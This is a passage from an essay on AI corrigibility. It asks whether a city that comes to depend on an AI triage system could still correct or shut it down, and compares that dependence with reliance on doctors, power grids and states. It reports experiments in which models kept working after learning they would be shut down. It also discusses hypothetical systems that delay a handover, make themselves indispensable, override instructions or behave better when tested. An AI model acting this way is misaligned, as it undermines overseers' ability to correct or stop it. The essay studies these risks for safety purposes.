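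The ventilator case also shows that caution alone does not make correction practical. Even when the machine counts as cautious, nobody would switch it off over a fault that made it noisy or slightly inaccurate. People switch off a faulty system when h > b + D. Caution limits only the withdrawal loss D, which is zero here, but the benefit b is the patient's life. A second ventilator makes the fault correctable because it provides the same benefit.

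The case is harder when people choose to give up their skills. Suppose the triage system warns the city every year that its nurses are losing practice, and each time the city chooses to spend the money on cancer treatment instead. By year five, switching the system off is worth −30, the same as if the system had schemed to get rid of the nurses. Caution leads to the same verdict in both cases because its formula includes only the value of the outcome, not who brought it about.

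Carey and Everitt accept that their conditions describe the system and the people together. A system is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular human and a particular interaction. The same triage software could therefore be cautious in a city that keeps its nurses and incautious in one that does not. They see an advantage in defining the property by behaviour and its consequences, because people can test it without knowing anything about the system's intentions. The disadvantage is that a well-behaved system can fail to meet the definition because of its users' choices.

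A system that had to remain cautious whatever its users did would sometimes need to overrule them or withdraw its help. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a similar choice. In one example, an agent works for a man who likes to get drunk on Friday nights, which leaves him temporarily less able to correct the agent. The agent could ignore the habit, suggest that he stop, or secretly drug him so that he no longer wants to drink. Potham and Harms consider it corrigible to make the suggestion and then accept a refusal. By the same standard, the system in the hospitals should warn the city about the nurses and then let the city decide. This system would not remain cautious whatever the city did, but a city that wants to govern itself would probably prefer it to one that stayed cautious by overruling the city or withdrawing its help.

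Carey and Everitt give the hard case of a system that runs an electricity network. Cutting its power without warning could black out a country, so the system fails on caution if that is what shutdown means. With the same software and operators, it might pass if shutdown means handing the network to human operators over the next hour and then stopping. Carey and Everitt note that researchers have given little attention to what shutdown should mean for advanced systems. Cutting the power may also achieve nothing if the system has passed its work to other agents.

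### An orderly return of control

An obvious fix is to include the handover in the definition. Carey and Everitt write that a system should ideally end its influence on the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". Potham and Harms give the example of an agent that is painting a car when its owner tells it to shut down. The agent asks whether to stop at once or put the paint away first, and it tidies up after the owner says it may. Potham and Harms regard this as corrigible. The agent's question matters because it leaves the owner free to say no.

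An orderly return could make a large difference for the hospitals. Suppose new nurses take two years to train, and the system keeps running until they are ready. With the 25-unit fault, the city spends two years at −15 and then returns to 0, losing 30 units. If it switched the system off at once while training nurses, it would lose 60. If it kept the system, it would lose 15 units every year. Leaving aside the cost of training, an orderly return is worthwhile for any lasting fault that does more than 10 units of harm a year, the same threshold as in year one.

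The calculation assumes that the city can leave the faulty system running for two more years. If the fault does 60 units of harm a year, running it for two years would lose 100 units, compared with 60 for switching it off at once. The two methods break even at 40 units of harm a year, and above that the city needs an immediate stop. A system with bad aims could also exploit a slow handover. The formula's definition of obedience sets no deadline, so the system might keep delaying the end of the handover and claim to be obeying. People should therefore be able to choose between an immediate stop and an orderly one, and the system should not make that choice.

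The system also needs a reason to prepare for shutdown. Carey and Everitt discuss an older method, utility indifference, which compensates a system for the reward it would lose by shutting down. A system trained this way plans as if no shutdown request will come, so it has no reason to look after anything that matters only during a shutdown. Under a later method, causal indifference, the system aims to do well whether or not the request comes, while ignoring any influence it has over that. If designers scored the shutdown case by how well the wards ran afterwards, a triage system would have a reason to keep its records in a form that nurses could read. This would extend the method, because Carey and Everitt use the shutdown score only to penalise a failure to shut down.

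Even a perfectly prepared AI system cannot hand over control unless people or another system can take over. The electricity network needs operators who can still balance supply and demand, and the hospitals need nurses or another system. An orderly return of control gives people time to create an alternative and makes an existing one easier to use, but they still need to have one.

### Who owes the alternative

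If correction requires an alternative, someone has to provide it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* compares a corrigible system to an employee who takes criticism, and notes that an employer may rely on being able to end the contract of an employee who doesn't. The comparison suggests that the system should not obstruct its replacement, while the people who use it are responsible for having a replacement available. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist who resigns should hand over the order book and should not have deliberately made it unreadable to others, but finding and paying a successor is the hospital's job. Few people would blame the pharmacist for being hard to replace if the hospital had cut the post of deputy pharmacist to save money.

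On this view, a system should tell people honestly how dependent they are becoming on it. It should not make itself harder to replace in order to stay in use, and it should help with the handover when they ask. The hospitals that use it are responsible for keeping skilled nurses available, because only they can hire nurses and give them time to practise. The supplier decides whether the hospitals can export their records and whether the system explains its rankings in terms a nurse could follow, so it is responsible for any obstacles there.

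People also have a technical reason not to leave the whole task to the system. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues its task with obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed constraints. Checking the caution constraint exactly would require specifying how much people value each outcome. But if designers could do that, they could build a system to pursue those values directly and would have much less need to correct it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training systems to prefer actions with small or reversible effects. A city can check part of the same condition more easily by counting its trained nurses.

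The division of responsibility is less clear when users cannot see what they are losing. The city can hardly be blamed for losing a skill it did not know mattered, and a capable system may notice the loss first. The system therefore has a strong duty to warn the city, even if nobody asks.

### Later accounts of corrigibility

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a system five aims in strict order of priority: defer to people, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, have little impact on other things, and do its task well. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify a failure on the aims above it. The second aim is a precise version of the working switch. It penalises the system for changing the probability that pressing the switch will shut it down. It does not cover what happens to people afterwards, so the hospitals' system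 could score perfectly on it in year five.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a system can accept every correction and still leave people worse off. To guarantee a benefit, the proofs assume vigilance and caution, as defined by Carey and Everitt. The caution assumption concerns the value of shutdown at the start, when the hospitals' system would satisfy it. In the version with many rounds, the guarantee also assumes that the worst expected value in any round without a safety failure is at least zero. A dependent city with a 25-unit fault violates that assumption, so the guarantee does not cover it.

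The aim of low impact is unlikely to protect the nurses, because Nayebi compares each action with what would have happened if the system had done nothing at that one step. A nurse's decision to retire does not depend on whether the system triages patients on a particular day, so the penalty for each day is close to zero, yet after five years of such days the nurses have gone. Nayebi's framework also includes a measure of lost control. Each action raises it by an amount the designer sets, and the framework forbids actions that raise the expected loss above what doing nothing would produce. Designers could protect alternatives by counting a recommendation to close the rota office as a risky action, but the framework does not require them to.

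*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) focuses on whether a system accepts updates to its goal, and treats shutdown as a special case. It defines a goal as corrigible if the best actions under it would be the same even if legitimate update signals could never change it. A system with such a goal has no reason to put effort into avoiding updates. Hudson shows how to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. The system first gets an imaginary option to reject updates without giving anything up, so it gains nothing by putting effort into other ways of avoiding them, such as unplugging the off switch. Training then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the system rejected updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The system takes the same actions as before and accepts the updates.

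Hudson tested this in simple grid puzzles. In one, an agent had to cross tiles that might shut it down and could press buttons to disable them. The converted agent usually disabled only the tile that sent illegitimate shutdown signals, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. The version of *Corrigibility Transformation* presented at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML adds tests on language models writing code. These tests all measure an agent's willingness to accept correction, but nobody in them depended on the agent, so they don't measure what people would lose if it were corrected.

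The conversion removes one route to dependence, because a system with such a goal gains nothing by making itself indispensable to avoid shutdown, but it does not remove dependence that arises as a side effect of good work. If a system with the original goal would retire the nurses to save money, so would a system with the converted goal. And because the scores are calculated as if the system keeps running, they give it no reason to prepare for the day it stops. Hudson writes that the method secures only one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions, obedience, and that designers could pursue the other two through their choice of the original goal. For example, if the original goal included keeping twenty nurses in practice, the converted goal would include it too. Hudson also concedes that shutting down systems on which society has come to rely could be worse than the harm they do, and that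 a system's willingness to accept updates does not mean that good updates exist. The account therefore does not require people to keep alternatives.

Max Harms's account of corrigibility comes closer to requiring that people keep alternatives. In *0. CAST* he describes corrigibility as the simple idea behind obedience, openness, low impact and willingness to be shut down, and argues for making it a system's only goal. Potham and Harms turn this into a research plan for systems whose overriding aim is to empower particular people to understand, guide and correct them. Their list of requirements for such a system does not include maintaining alternatives to it. But if people depend on a system too much to switch it off, they have less power to correct it, so a system with this aim would have a reason to warn them whenever an alternative was about to disappear. Potham and Harms also want researchers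 to test whether such systems prevent the "gradual" disempowerment of the people they serve.

Potham and Harms's examples suggest that the system would advise but not insist. In one, an agent told to cut waiting times at a clinic notices that the new schedule is hard on elderly patients, and quietly gives them more time. They count this as a failure of corrigibility because the agent acted on its own weighing of needs instead of its instructions. By the same standard, a triage system should not slow itself down to keep nurses in practice unless someone has told it to. Much also depends on whose power the system protects. If the designated people are the supplier's engineers, the system could preserve their power to correct it while the hospitals lost all their alternatives.

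Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, narrows the subject by restating the 2015 criteria and keeping only the first, which concerns compliance with shutdown. He then asks how hard it is to build competent systems that shut down on request when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This version of the problem doesn't require people to keep alternatives. Such a requirement is hardly needed, because even a city that depended on a system would switch it off if it threatened something worse than its loss.

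Thorstad argues that people who expect corrigible systems to be hard to build need more assumptions and evidence than they have given. He discusses an experiment on thirteen models in which the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, carried on with a set of problems in 88% to 95% of runs after learning that the next step would shut them down. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to let the shutdown happen. Nobody in the experiment was in danger, and Thorstad doubts that it shows how models would behave in a catastrophe. If he is right that compliance is easier to secure than many people fear, more of the remaining difficulty lies with the people who must decide whether to ask a system to shut down.

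An AI system can accept correction even if its users have no alternative to it, and a supplier could in principle demonstrate once, for all customers, that its system doesn't resist correction. But users need alternatives, such as trained staff or another system, to cope when the system is switched off. Because this depends on the customer as well as the software, a supplier's proof of corrigibility doesn't establish whether a particular hospital could manage a shutdown. A hospital board would have to assess that for its own hospitals, and reassess it as nurses retire.

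## Reliance on doctors and utilities

People depend on doctors and power companies for their lives, and few call this a safety problem. A patient under anaesthetic cannot check the surgeon's work, and a ventilator stops without power. One objection is therefore that a city has no special reason to worry about depending on an AI system that has proved just as reliable. This is a good objection, because it would be hard to believe a theory that made surgery and mains electricity unacceptable. Whether it applies to the triage system depends on why people accept their dependence on doctors and utilities. The relevant questions are who checks the doctor or the company, what people have left if it fails, and how anyone corrects a fault discovered years later.

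### One doctor and the whole profession

A woman who needs a new hip depends on a surgeon whose skill she usually cannot judge, and if he works privately, he earns more by recommending the operation. The law deals with this partly by giving doctors duties. Canadian courts hold that doctors owe their patients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put their patients' interests before their own, as a trustee must for the people whose money he manages. English courts have mostly avoided the term, but doctors in England must still take reasonable care and follow the rules of their profession. Such duties specify whose interests a doctor should serve, though they don't guarantee that the doctor will comply. People who call an AI system "aligned" often don't specify whose interests it should serve.

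Licensing and review are meant to catch unfit doctors. In Britain the General Medical Council decides who may practise, colleagues appraise each doctor every year, and every five years a senior doctor advises on whether they are still fit to work. A patient with doubts can ask for a second opinion. All these checks rely on other doctors, because hardly anyone else can tell good surgery from bad.

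A patient depends much more on the medical profession than on any one doctor. If her surgeon falls ill, another can operate. But she has no similar alternative to the profession itself, and a second opinion is little help when all doctors make the same mistake. For centuries doctors bled patients for many illnesses, and a second doctor would often have given the same advice. Doctors eventually corrected this themselves by comparing the results of different treatments. They could do so without closing the hospitals, because doctors who doubted a treatment could stop using it while others kept using it.

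If every hospital uses the same AI model, people depend on it as much as they depend on the medical profession, but it makes the same mistakes at every hospital, as a single doctor would. If one copy makes a triage error, a second opinion from another copy would be useless because it would repeat the error.

### The surgeon Ian Paterson

The case of Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the English West Midlands, is a severe test of these checks. The *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) describes how he left breast tissue behind in some mastectomies, which could allow cancer to return, and operated on other people who did not need surgery. One hospital had temporarily suspended him in 1996 after he exposed a patient to harm. In 1998 a public hospital trust appointed him as a specialist breast surgeon, and he also treated private patients at hospitals that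 the company Spire later took over.

An oncologist at the trust raised concerns about Paterson in 2003. The trust investigated but did not act on everything in the report that followed. In 2007 a newly appointed breast surgeon and two oncologists complained, and that December six colleagues wrote to the chief executive. The trust told Paterson to stop doing the incomplete mastectomies but let him go on operating. It finally suspended him in 2011, and Spire suspended him later that year. In 2017 a court convicted him of wounding ten of his private patients, and he is serving a 20-year sentence.

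Routine monitoring had not flagged Paterson. A Spire manager told the inquiry that his infection rates, repeat operations and complaints had looked normal. The inquiry did not find this surprising, since many of his patients had not been ill. Oncologists treating the same patients did notice, because they could see how much tissue he had left behind. The hospitals' triage system could likewise pass routine checks, such as waiting times and complaints, while ranking patients badly.

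The trust also took eight years to act on the concerns, although other surgeons could have taken over his patients. The withdrawal loss was small compared with the harm, so under the formula for switching off a faulty system, the trust should have suspended him as soon as it understood the problem. One colleague recalled the chief executive worrying that Paterson would sue. New managers did not hear about the earlier complaints when they arrived, and staff who spoke up described bullying. Two family doctors said a Spire manager had told them that Paterson brought in too much money to suspend. The manager denied it, and the inquiry could not establish who was right. The formula assumes a board that knows about the harm and weighs it fairly, and Paterson's employers failed to do either. Having an alternative reduces the loss from correcting a fault, but people can still fail to correct it.

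Once the hospitals acted, they needed other doctors to find out what Paterson had done. The trust invited 12 high-risk patients for review in June 2009, extended the recall to 37, and in 2011 began recalling all his mastectomy patients at one hospital. At first many patients saw staff who had worked with him, and independent surgeons became involved later. More than 30 of the trust's patients who gave evidence learned that he had left tissue behind, and the trust offered them further treatment. More than 30 private patients learned they had never needed their operations, and no one could reverse them. Almost a third of the patients who gave evidence said nobody had recalled them. In 2020 the inquiry recommended recalling all 11,000 of his patients, according to the UK Parliament's *Health Minister gives statement on the Paterson inquiry* (2020).

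This was a poor correction, but it would have been much worse if Paterson had been the only breast surgeon in the country. Nobody could have examined his patients properly or finished the operations he had left incomplete, and the trust would have had a strong reason to keep him at work.

Second opinions did little to expose Paterson. The UK Government's *Government response to the independent inquiry report* (2021) accepted that patients lacked the information they needed to seek one. Paterson gave patients false accounts of their condition, and someone who trusts such an account sees no reason to consult anyone else. Patients in the hypothetical city would have the same difficulty, because they would not know when the system had wrongly placed them below someone less ill.

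An AI system would be easier to correct than Paterson was in one respect. He kept inadequate records and mislabelled procedures, so reviewers could not always tell what he had done. If the triage system logs each case, the hospitals could run a repaired version on the old cases and list every patient whose ranking changed. That might take days rather than the years the trust took. Someone would still have to judge which ranking was right.

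### When doctors and nurses strike

Strikes remove many health workers at once, so they may give some indication of how much people depend on the profession. *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon et al., 2022) combined 14 studies of deaths in hospital, covering about 770,000 admissions during strikes and just over a million at other times. The risk of dying during a strike was 0.91 times the usual risk (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.31), which is compatible with a fall of more than a third or a rise of nearly a third. Essex and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. *The impact of strike action on patient morbidity* (Essex, Milligan et al., 2022) reviewed 15 studies of outcomes other than death, such as the control of high blood pressure. Most of these studies found neutral or mixed effects.

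Most of these patients still had doctors, so we can't conclude that patients can manage without them. When junior doctors went on strike in South Korea, Spain and New Zealand, senior doctors treated the emergency patients. A Boston hospital hired replacement nurses for a five-day strike. Seven improvised aid stations operated in Jerusalem during a 118-day doctors' strike in 1983. Essex and colleagues say such arrangements might explain why they found no effect. If so, the studies mostly measure what happens when part of a profession stops work and the rest covers for it.

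Strikes with less cover are harder to interpret. During a 2014 strike in Mombasa, deaths at the main public hospital fell by 37.5% but attendance fell by 67.2%, so deaths per patient nearly doubled, perhaps because only the sickest people still came. *The impact of the nurses’, doctors’ and clinical officer strikes on mortality* (Kaguthi, Nduba and Adam, 2020) followed four Kenyan hospitals through a series of strikes that began with a 100-day strike by most public doctors. Hospital deaths fell during the doctors' strike, even though the doctors' union had made no substantial provision for emergencies. Many public facilities had closed, and hospitals record fewer deaths when they admit fewer patients. Some of the people turned away may have died at home, and a study of hospital records would miss those deaths.

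Only three studies in the meta-analysis counted deaths across a whole population, and none found a significant increase that it could attribute to a strike. But a study of 50 nurses' strikes in New York State found that they raised deaths in hospital by 18.3%. It was one of the better studies in the set, though Essex and colleagues still rated its certainty as low.

For the hospital board, the strikes are fairly good evidence that a reserve works, because senior doctors who normally did other work kept emergency departments open for days or weeks. The strikes are much weaker evidence about a city with no reserve, and almost no evidence about losing a profession for good, since strikers keep their skills and intend to come back.

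### When a provider can exploit dependence

In a 1988 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Robert Goodin held that one party can exploit another's dependence only if four conditions are met. The relationship must be unequal, the weaker party must need what the stronger one supplies, the weaker party must depend on that particular supplier, and the supplier must have discretion over what it provides.

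| Condition | One doctor | Power company | Hospital AI in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vital need | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Single provider | Rarely, except in emergencies and remote places | Yes, for the wires | Yes, unless a rival system is ready |
| Provider's discretion | Limited by professional duties | Limited by law | Depends on the contract and on who controls the system |

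Because exploitation needs all four conditions, a society can prevent it by removing one. Patients are protected mostly by having more than one doctor to choose from. A second set of power lines down every street would be wasteful, so the law leaves the power company as the only provider and restricts its discretion.

With the hospital AI, the stronger party could be the supplier or the system. A contract can limit what the supplier may charge or change. A corrigible system has little discretion because people can overrule it, and an aligned one would not use its discretion against them. For exploitation, Goodin's conditions therefore fit the view that dependence matters only when interests diverge, since a provider who could exploit people would also have to want to do so.

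But having a single provider also makes an honest mistake hard to correct, even when the provider's discretion is limited. A price cap could stop the owner of the hospitals' system from charging more in year five than in year one, but the hospitals would still fall to −30 if a fault forced them to switch the system off.

### Electricity

In many countries households can choose their electricity supplier but not the company that runs the wires. The law usually obliges the network company to connect anyone in its area who meets its terms, and a regulator limits its charges. Hospitals keep backup generators, in many places because the law or an accrediting body requires them. Grid operators plan for a "black start", which means restarting a dead grid with power stations that can start without outside electricity.

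Spain and Portugal needed all of this on 28 April 2025, when both countries' mainland grids went down completely at 12:33. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost about 25,600 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, and the collapse took around 90 seconds. Both grids had an automatic defence that disconnects some customers to save the rest, which helps when a grid has too little power but does not bring high voltage down. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) explains that the defence activated but could not stop the blackout because the trouble came from excessive voltage.

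After the Iberian blackout, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), restored power to its first substation at 12:43, using electricity from France. The restart relied on hydroelectric plants and on help from France and Morocco (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025, *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula*). By 4:00 the next morning every substation on the Spanish transmission grid had power, and by 7:00 Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand. However, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some of the power stations meant to start without power from the grid failed to do so, and the investigators recommended testing them every three years.

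France could help because its grid was still running. Automatic equipment had cut the connection to Spain within seconds, before the collapse could spread.

Euronews (2025) reported that hospitals kept their emergency departments open on generators and postponed non-urgent work. Ambulance services had more trouble. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) found that no ambulance service in the country had a plan for a blackout. When mobile networks failed, some services still had older radios, but staff rarely used them and often did not know how to, so Shelby would call that fallback fictional.

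At least one patient died during the 2025 Iberian blackout when a home ventilator lost power. Officials reported eight deaths in all, four involving fires or fumes from the candles, heaters and generators that people used in place of mains power. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a 95% credible interval from 28 to 300. It detected no increase in Portugal. An earlier study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), put the Spanish figure at 147, with an interval from −35 to 330. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the full week, possibly because some very frail people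 died a few days sooner than they otherwise would have.

Half a day without electricity in Spain may have killed well over a hundred people, even though the weather was mild and the hospitals' generators were running. Nobody concluded that Spain should stop depending on electricity. This is the strongest support for the objection, because it shows that people reasonably accept dependence on something whose loss would do great harm. They accept it with backup power for urgent uses and a practical way to restore the supply in place.

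People also expect someone independent to find out what went wrong. European law required an expert panel, and its 49 members were led by two people from Austrian and Hungarian grid operators that the blackout had not affected. After almost eleven months, the panel reported that several weaknesses had combined. For example, many power plants had protective settings that did not match the requirements, and staff had to switch some of the equipment for lowering the voltage by hand, which took too long. Some of these faults had existed unnoticed, as people worry that faults in AI might. But engineers can reset one power plant at a time while the others keep running, so people who depend on electricity seldom have to go without it while a fault is corrected. An AI model is harder to repair in pieces, since retraining it to remove one fault can alter its behaviour elsewhere.

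### Exit plans for financial firms

A power company's duties protect customers when it wants to raise prices or cut them off, but they are less useful to customers who want to leave. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology supplier they rely on for a critical or important function.

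Under the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the strategy must allow for the supplier's possible failure and for a decline in the quality of its service. A firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its own business or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan. Contracts for these functions must also include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running. Such a clause would help the hospitals take back control in an orderly way, because the supplier could not cut them off while they trained new nurses.

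These rules do not assume that the supplier is acting in bad faith. A bank must plan how it would leave a cloud computing company, even one with a spotless record. A firm must also be able to end a contract that prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively, whether or not the service is at fault. Under a similar rule for hospitals, the city could end its contract if inspectors had no way to tell good triage from bad, even if the triage was excellent.

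The Act does not cover hospitals. It has applied only since January 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well its exit plans work in a crisis. Every bank could name the same rival supplier in its plan, and that supplier might not have the capacity to serve them all. A bank can also satisfy the rule by switching from one AI supplier to another, without keeping any staff who could do the work without AI. Switching would be enough if the first supplier went bankrupt, but not if both suppliers' systems had the same fault.

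### How far the comparison extends to AI

The comparison does show that people can reasonably depend on some things they cannot fully replace. Spanish hospitals keep enough generators for the patients who would die without power, not a second national grid, and the city could treat triage in the same way. Suppose it kept only enough nurses practised in triage to sort the most urgent cases, and that this raised the value of switching off in year five from −30 to −10. The board would then switch the system off for any fault that did more than 20 units of harm a year, instead of 40, so it would correct the 25-unit fault that it would otherwise have tolerated.

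But the comparison does not show that a good record is enough reason to close the rota office. People depend on doctors and electricity under certain conditions, such as having other doctors, generators, and investigators who understand the work and do not answer to whoever made the mistake. AI systems now meet some of these conditions. Several companies sell capable models, a developer can often restore an earlier version within days, and most hospitals still employ people who can do the work themselves. Outside organisations such as METR review some developers' safety claims, but with the developers' permission. The panel on the blackout, by contrast, had a legal mandate, and its members came from thirteen countries' grid operators and from national regulators.

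Reviewers of AI also have a harder job than the engineers did, because an AI model, unlike a power station, may recognise a test and behave better during it. Paterson could mislead people too, but his colleagues could look at the tissue he had left behind. A city similarly needs people who can examine the patients and judge the triage without relying on the system's own account.

Cities could lose several of these protections without deciding to. Rival systems may come to share one model, and staff may lose practice, as the Polish endoscopy study suggests. Medical work trains the next generation of doctors, so a country that strikes off a bad surgeon has others who can replace him and inspect his work. But when an AI system takes over triage, nurses lose the work that taught them how to do it. After enough years, the city would be short of both nurses who can do triage and inspectors, because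 it used to recruit inspectors from among those nurses.

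## Reliance on states and on benevolent rulers

Hardly anyone can do without a state, whereas a patient can look for another surgeon and a hospital can buy a generator. Even moving abroad only exchanges one state for another. People rely on the state to stop others from robbing or killing them, but the police and soldiers who protect them could also oppress them. If people can reasonably accept this dependence, it may seem odd to object to depending on a well-behaved AI system. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people should accept dependence on a state, and on what conditions.

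### Hobbes and Locke

Thomas Hobbes lived through the English civil war and concluded that subjects should have no power to remove their ruler. His chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, in *Leviathan* (1651), begins with people who agree among themselves to treat the decisions of one ruler, or one assembly, as their own. The ruler promises them nothing, so he cannot break the agreement. If some subjects claimed he had broken it and others disagreed, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute, and they would have to fight. Hobbes also opposed dividing the ruler's powers, because a ruler who gives away command of the army cannot enforce the judgments of his courts. He blamed the civil war on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared power.

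Hobbes knew that this left subjects exposed to a bad ruler. He answered that the worst any government is likely to do is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of civil war. He also thought rulers gain little by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on theirs.

Hobbes thought the withdrawal loss was so large that almost no fault in a ruler could justify removing him. This is a reason to put up with a bad ruler when the only alternative is chaos. To argue for giving up alternatives in advance, Hobbes also needs to claim that the alternatives cause the chaos. A rival parliament with its own army can start a war, but the trained nurses in the hospital example are much less dangerous to keep. They might disagree with the triage system in an emergency, but the hospitals can decide beforehand whose ranking staff should follow.

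John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people give a ruler power on trust and can take it back if he uses it against them. Locke thought absolute monarchy was not a form of civil government, because people form a society partly to have a judge for their disputes, and no one can judge a dispute between an absolute monarch and his subjects.

Locke expected critics to object that a right to resist would lead to constant rebellion. He replied that people put up with serious mistakes and bad laws, and rise up only when "a long train of abuses" shows them where their rulers are heading. He added that people are slow to fix even faults that everyone admits. Locke meant this to reassure his critics, but it also supports the worry that people who depend on a system will knowingly live with its faults.

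Locke also saw that people can lose the means to resist before they have a reason to. He called it mockery to tell people they may look after their liberty once they are in chains, and concluded that they must also have a right to prevent tyranny. By the same reasoning, the city should object when the rota office is about to close, not after someone finds a fault. People must also be able to use this right. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out in discussing superintelligent AI, a formal power to override a system is not enough if nobody can exercise it in practice.

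### Leaving and complaining

Some defenders of government argue that people who stay in a country have silently agreed to obey its ruler. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can really choose to leave. Hume wrote that we might as well claim that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and who would drown if he leapt off, freely consents to the captain's rule by staying on board.

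The hospitals are in a similar position when they renew their contract in year five. They may be renewing because they are trapped, so the renewal is poor evidence that they are satisfied. Hume also observed that human generations overlap, unlike those of butterflies, so new people constantly arrive and have to fit into arrangements that others made. A child born in the city in year six, for example, had no say in the closure of the rota office.

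Hume did not think this lack of consent justified revolt, because he expected violent changes to a constitution to do more harm than good. Similarly, the hospitals' patients would gain nothing if the board switched the system off to make a point about consent.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation serves people badly, they can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Hume's passenger cannot leave, so he can only complain. Exit and voice can support each other, since managers have more reason to listen to a customer who might go elsewhere.

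But Hirschman also described how exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly despite competition from lorries, because the customers most likely to complain had switched to them and the railway could count on public money to cover the loss. An alternative to the triage system could have the same effect if only the best-run hospitals could afford it. Once they switched, the supplier would hear less from the customers best able to spot faults, and the remaining hospitals might get a worse system.

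### What keeps states correctable

Elections let people replace a government without having to live without one. The same judges, tax officials and nurses go to work the day after a change of government. Removing a ruler looks disastrous in Hobbes's argument because he compared having a ruler with having none, whereas voters choose between one set of rulers and another. In the formula for replacing a faulty system, the time without a working version is close to zero, so voters can act on quite small faults and don't have to prove that the government has done anything wrong. The city would have something similar if it could change triage systems on a fixed date without interrupting care. However, voters can respond only to what they notice, and they might not notice bad triage if waiting times stayed short.

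Separate institutions can correct faults between elections. Courts can strike down a minister's decision, and legislatures can refuse to fund it. Central banks decide many things without asking voters, but they remain correctable partly because legislators can change their mandates and occasionally do, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes. Many countries have lived peacefully under divided powers for generations, although Hobbes expected such division to end in war. These checks work because the people who apply them can understand the decisions they review. A legislature can hire economists as good as the central bank's, but nobody could hire people to match an AI system far more capable than every human expert.

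Rulers also need taxes, soldiers and workers, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may protect people more than voting does. States funded by oil provide a partial test, because they need less tax.

Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. One explanation is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less of it. Such a government can also pay for more police and soldiers.

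Countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800. It found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross's *The Big Oil Change* (2014) replied that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over the industry in the 1970s, and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after that. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, so oil may do more to keep autocrats in power than to create them.

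Jonathan Weigel (2020) tested the effect of taxation more directly in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*. In Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the provincial government ran a campaign to collect property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Residents of those neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an assessment of the government. Taxation increased participation, but this result does not show that officials listened to residents.

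This evidence moderately supports the view that governments are more accountable to their people when they depend on them for money. It comes from a milder case than AI could create, because even an oil-rich government needs human soldiers and officials.

### A model of AI that needs people

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with a mathematical model of natural selection.

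The model contains families of AI systems, each with many copies that share the same software and infrastructure. In every training cycle, a copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people, which Lo and Zhao call alignment, or spends everything on making more copies. With probability p, a failure strikes all the copies at once, and they survive only if people restore them or AI systems can restore themselves. People restore a copy that helped them with probability s and a copy that did not with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people direct their help. Families that grow faster over the long run come to outnumber the rest. The model does not assume that any AI system plans ahead or cares about people.

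Helping people slows a family's growth in ordinary cycles but protects it when a failure comes, much as insurance would. If people offer nothing except restoration, selection favours families in which the share of copies that help is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1),

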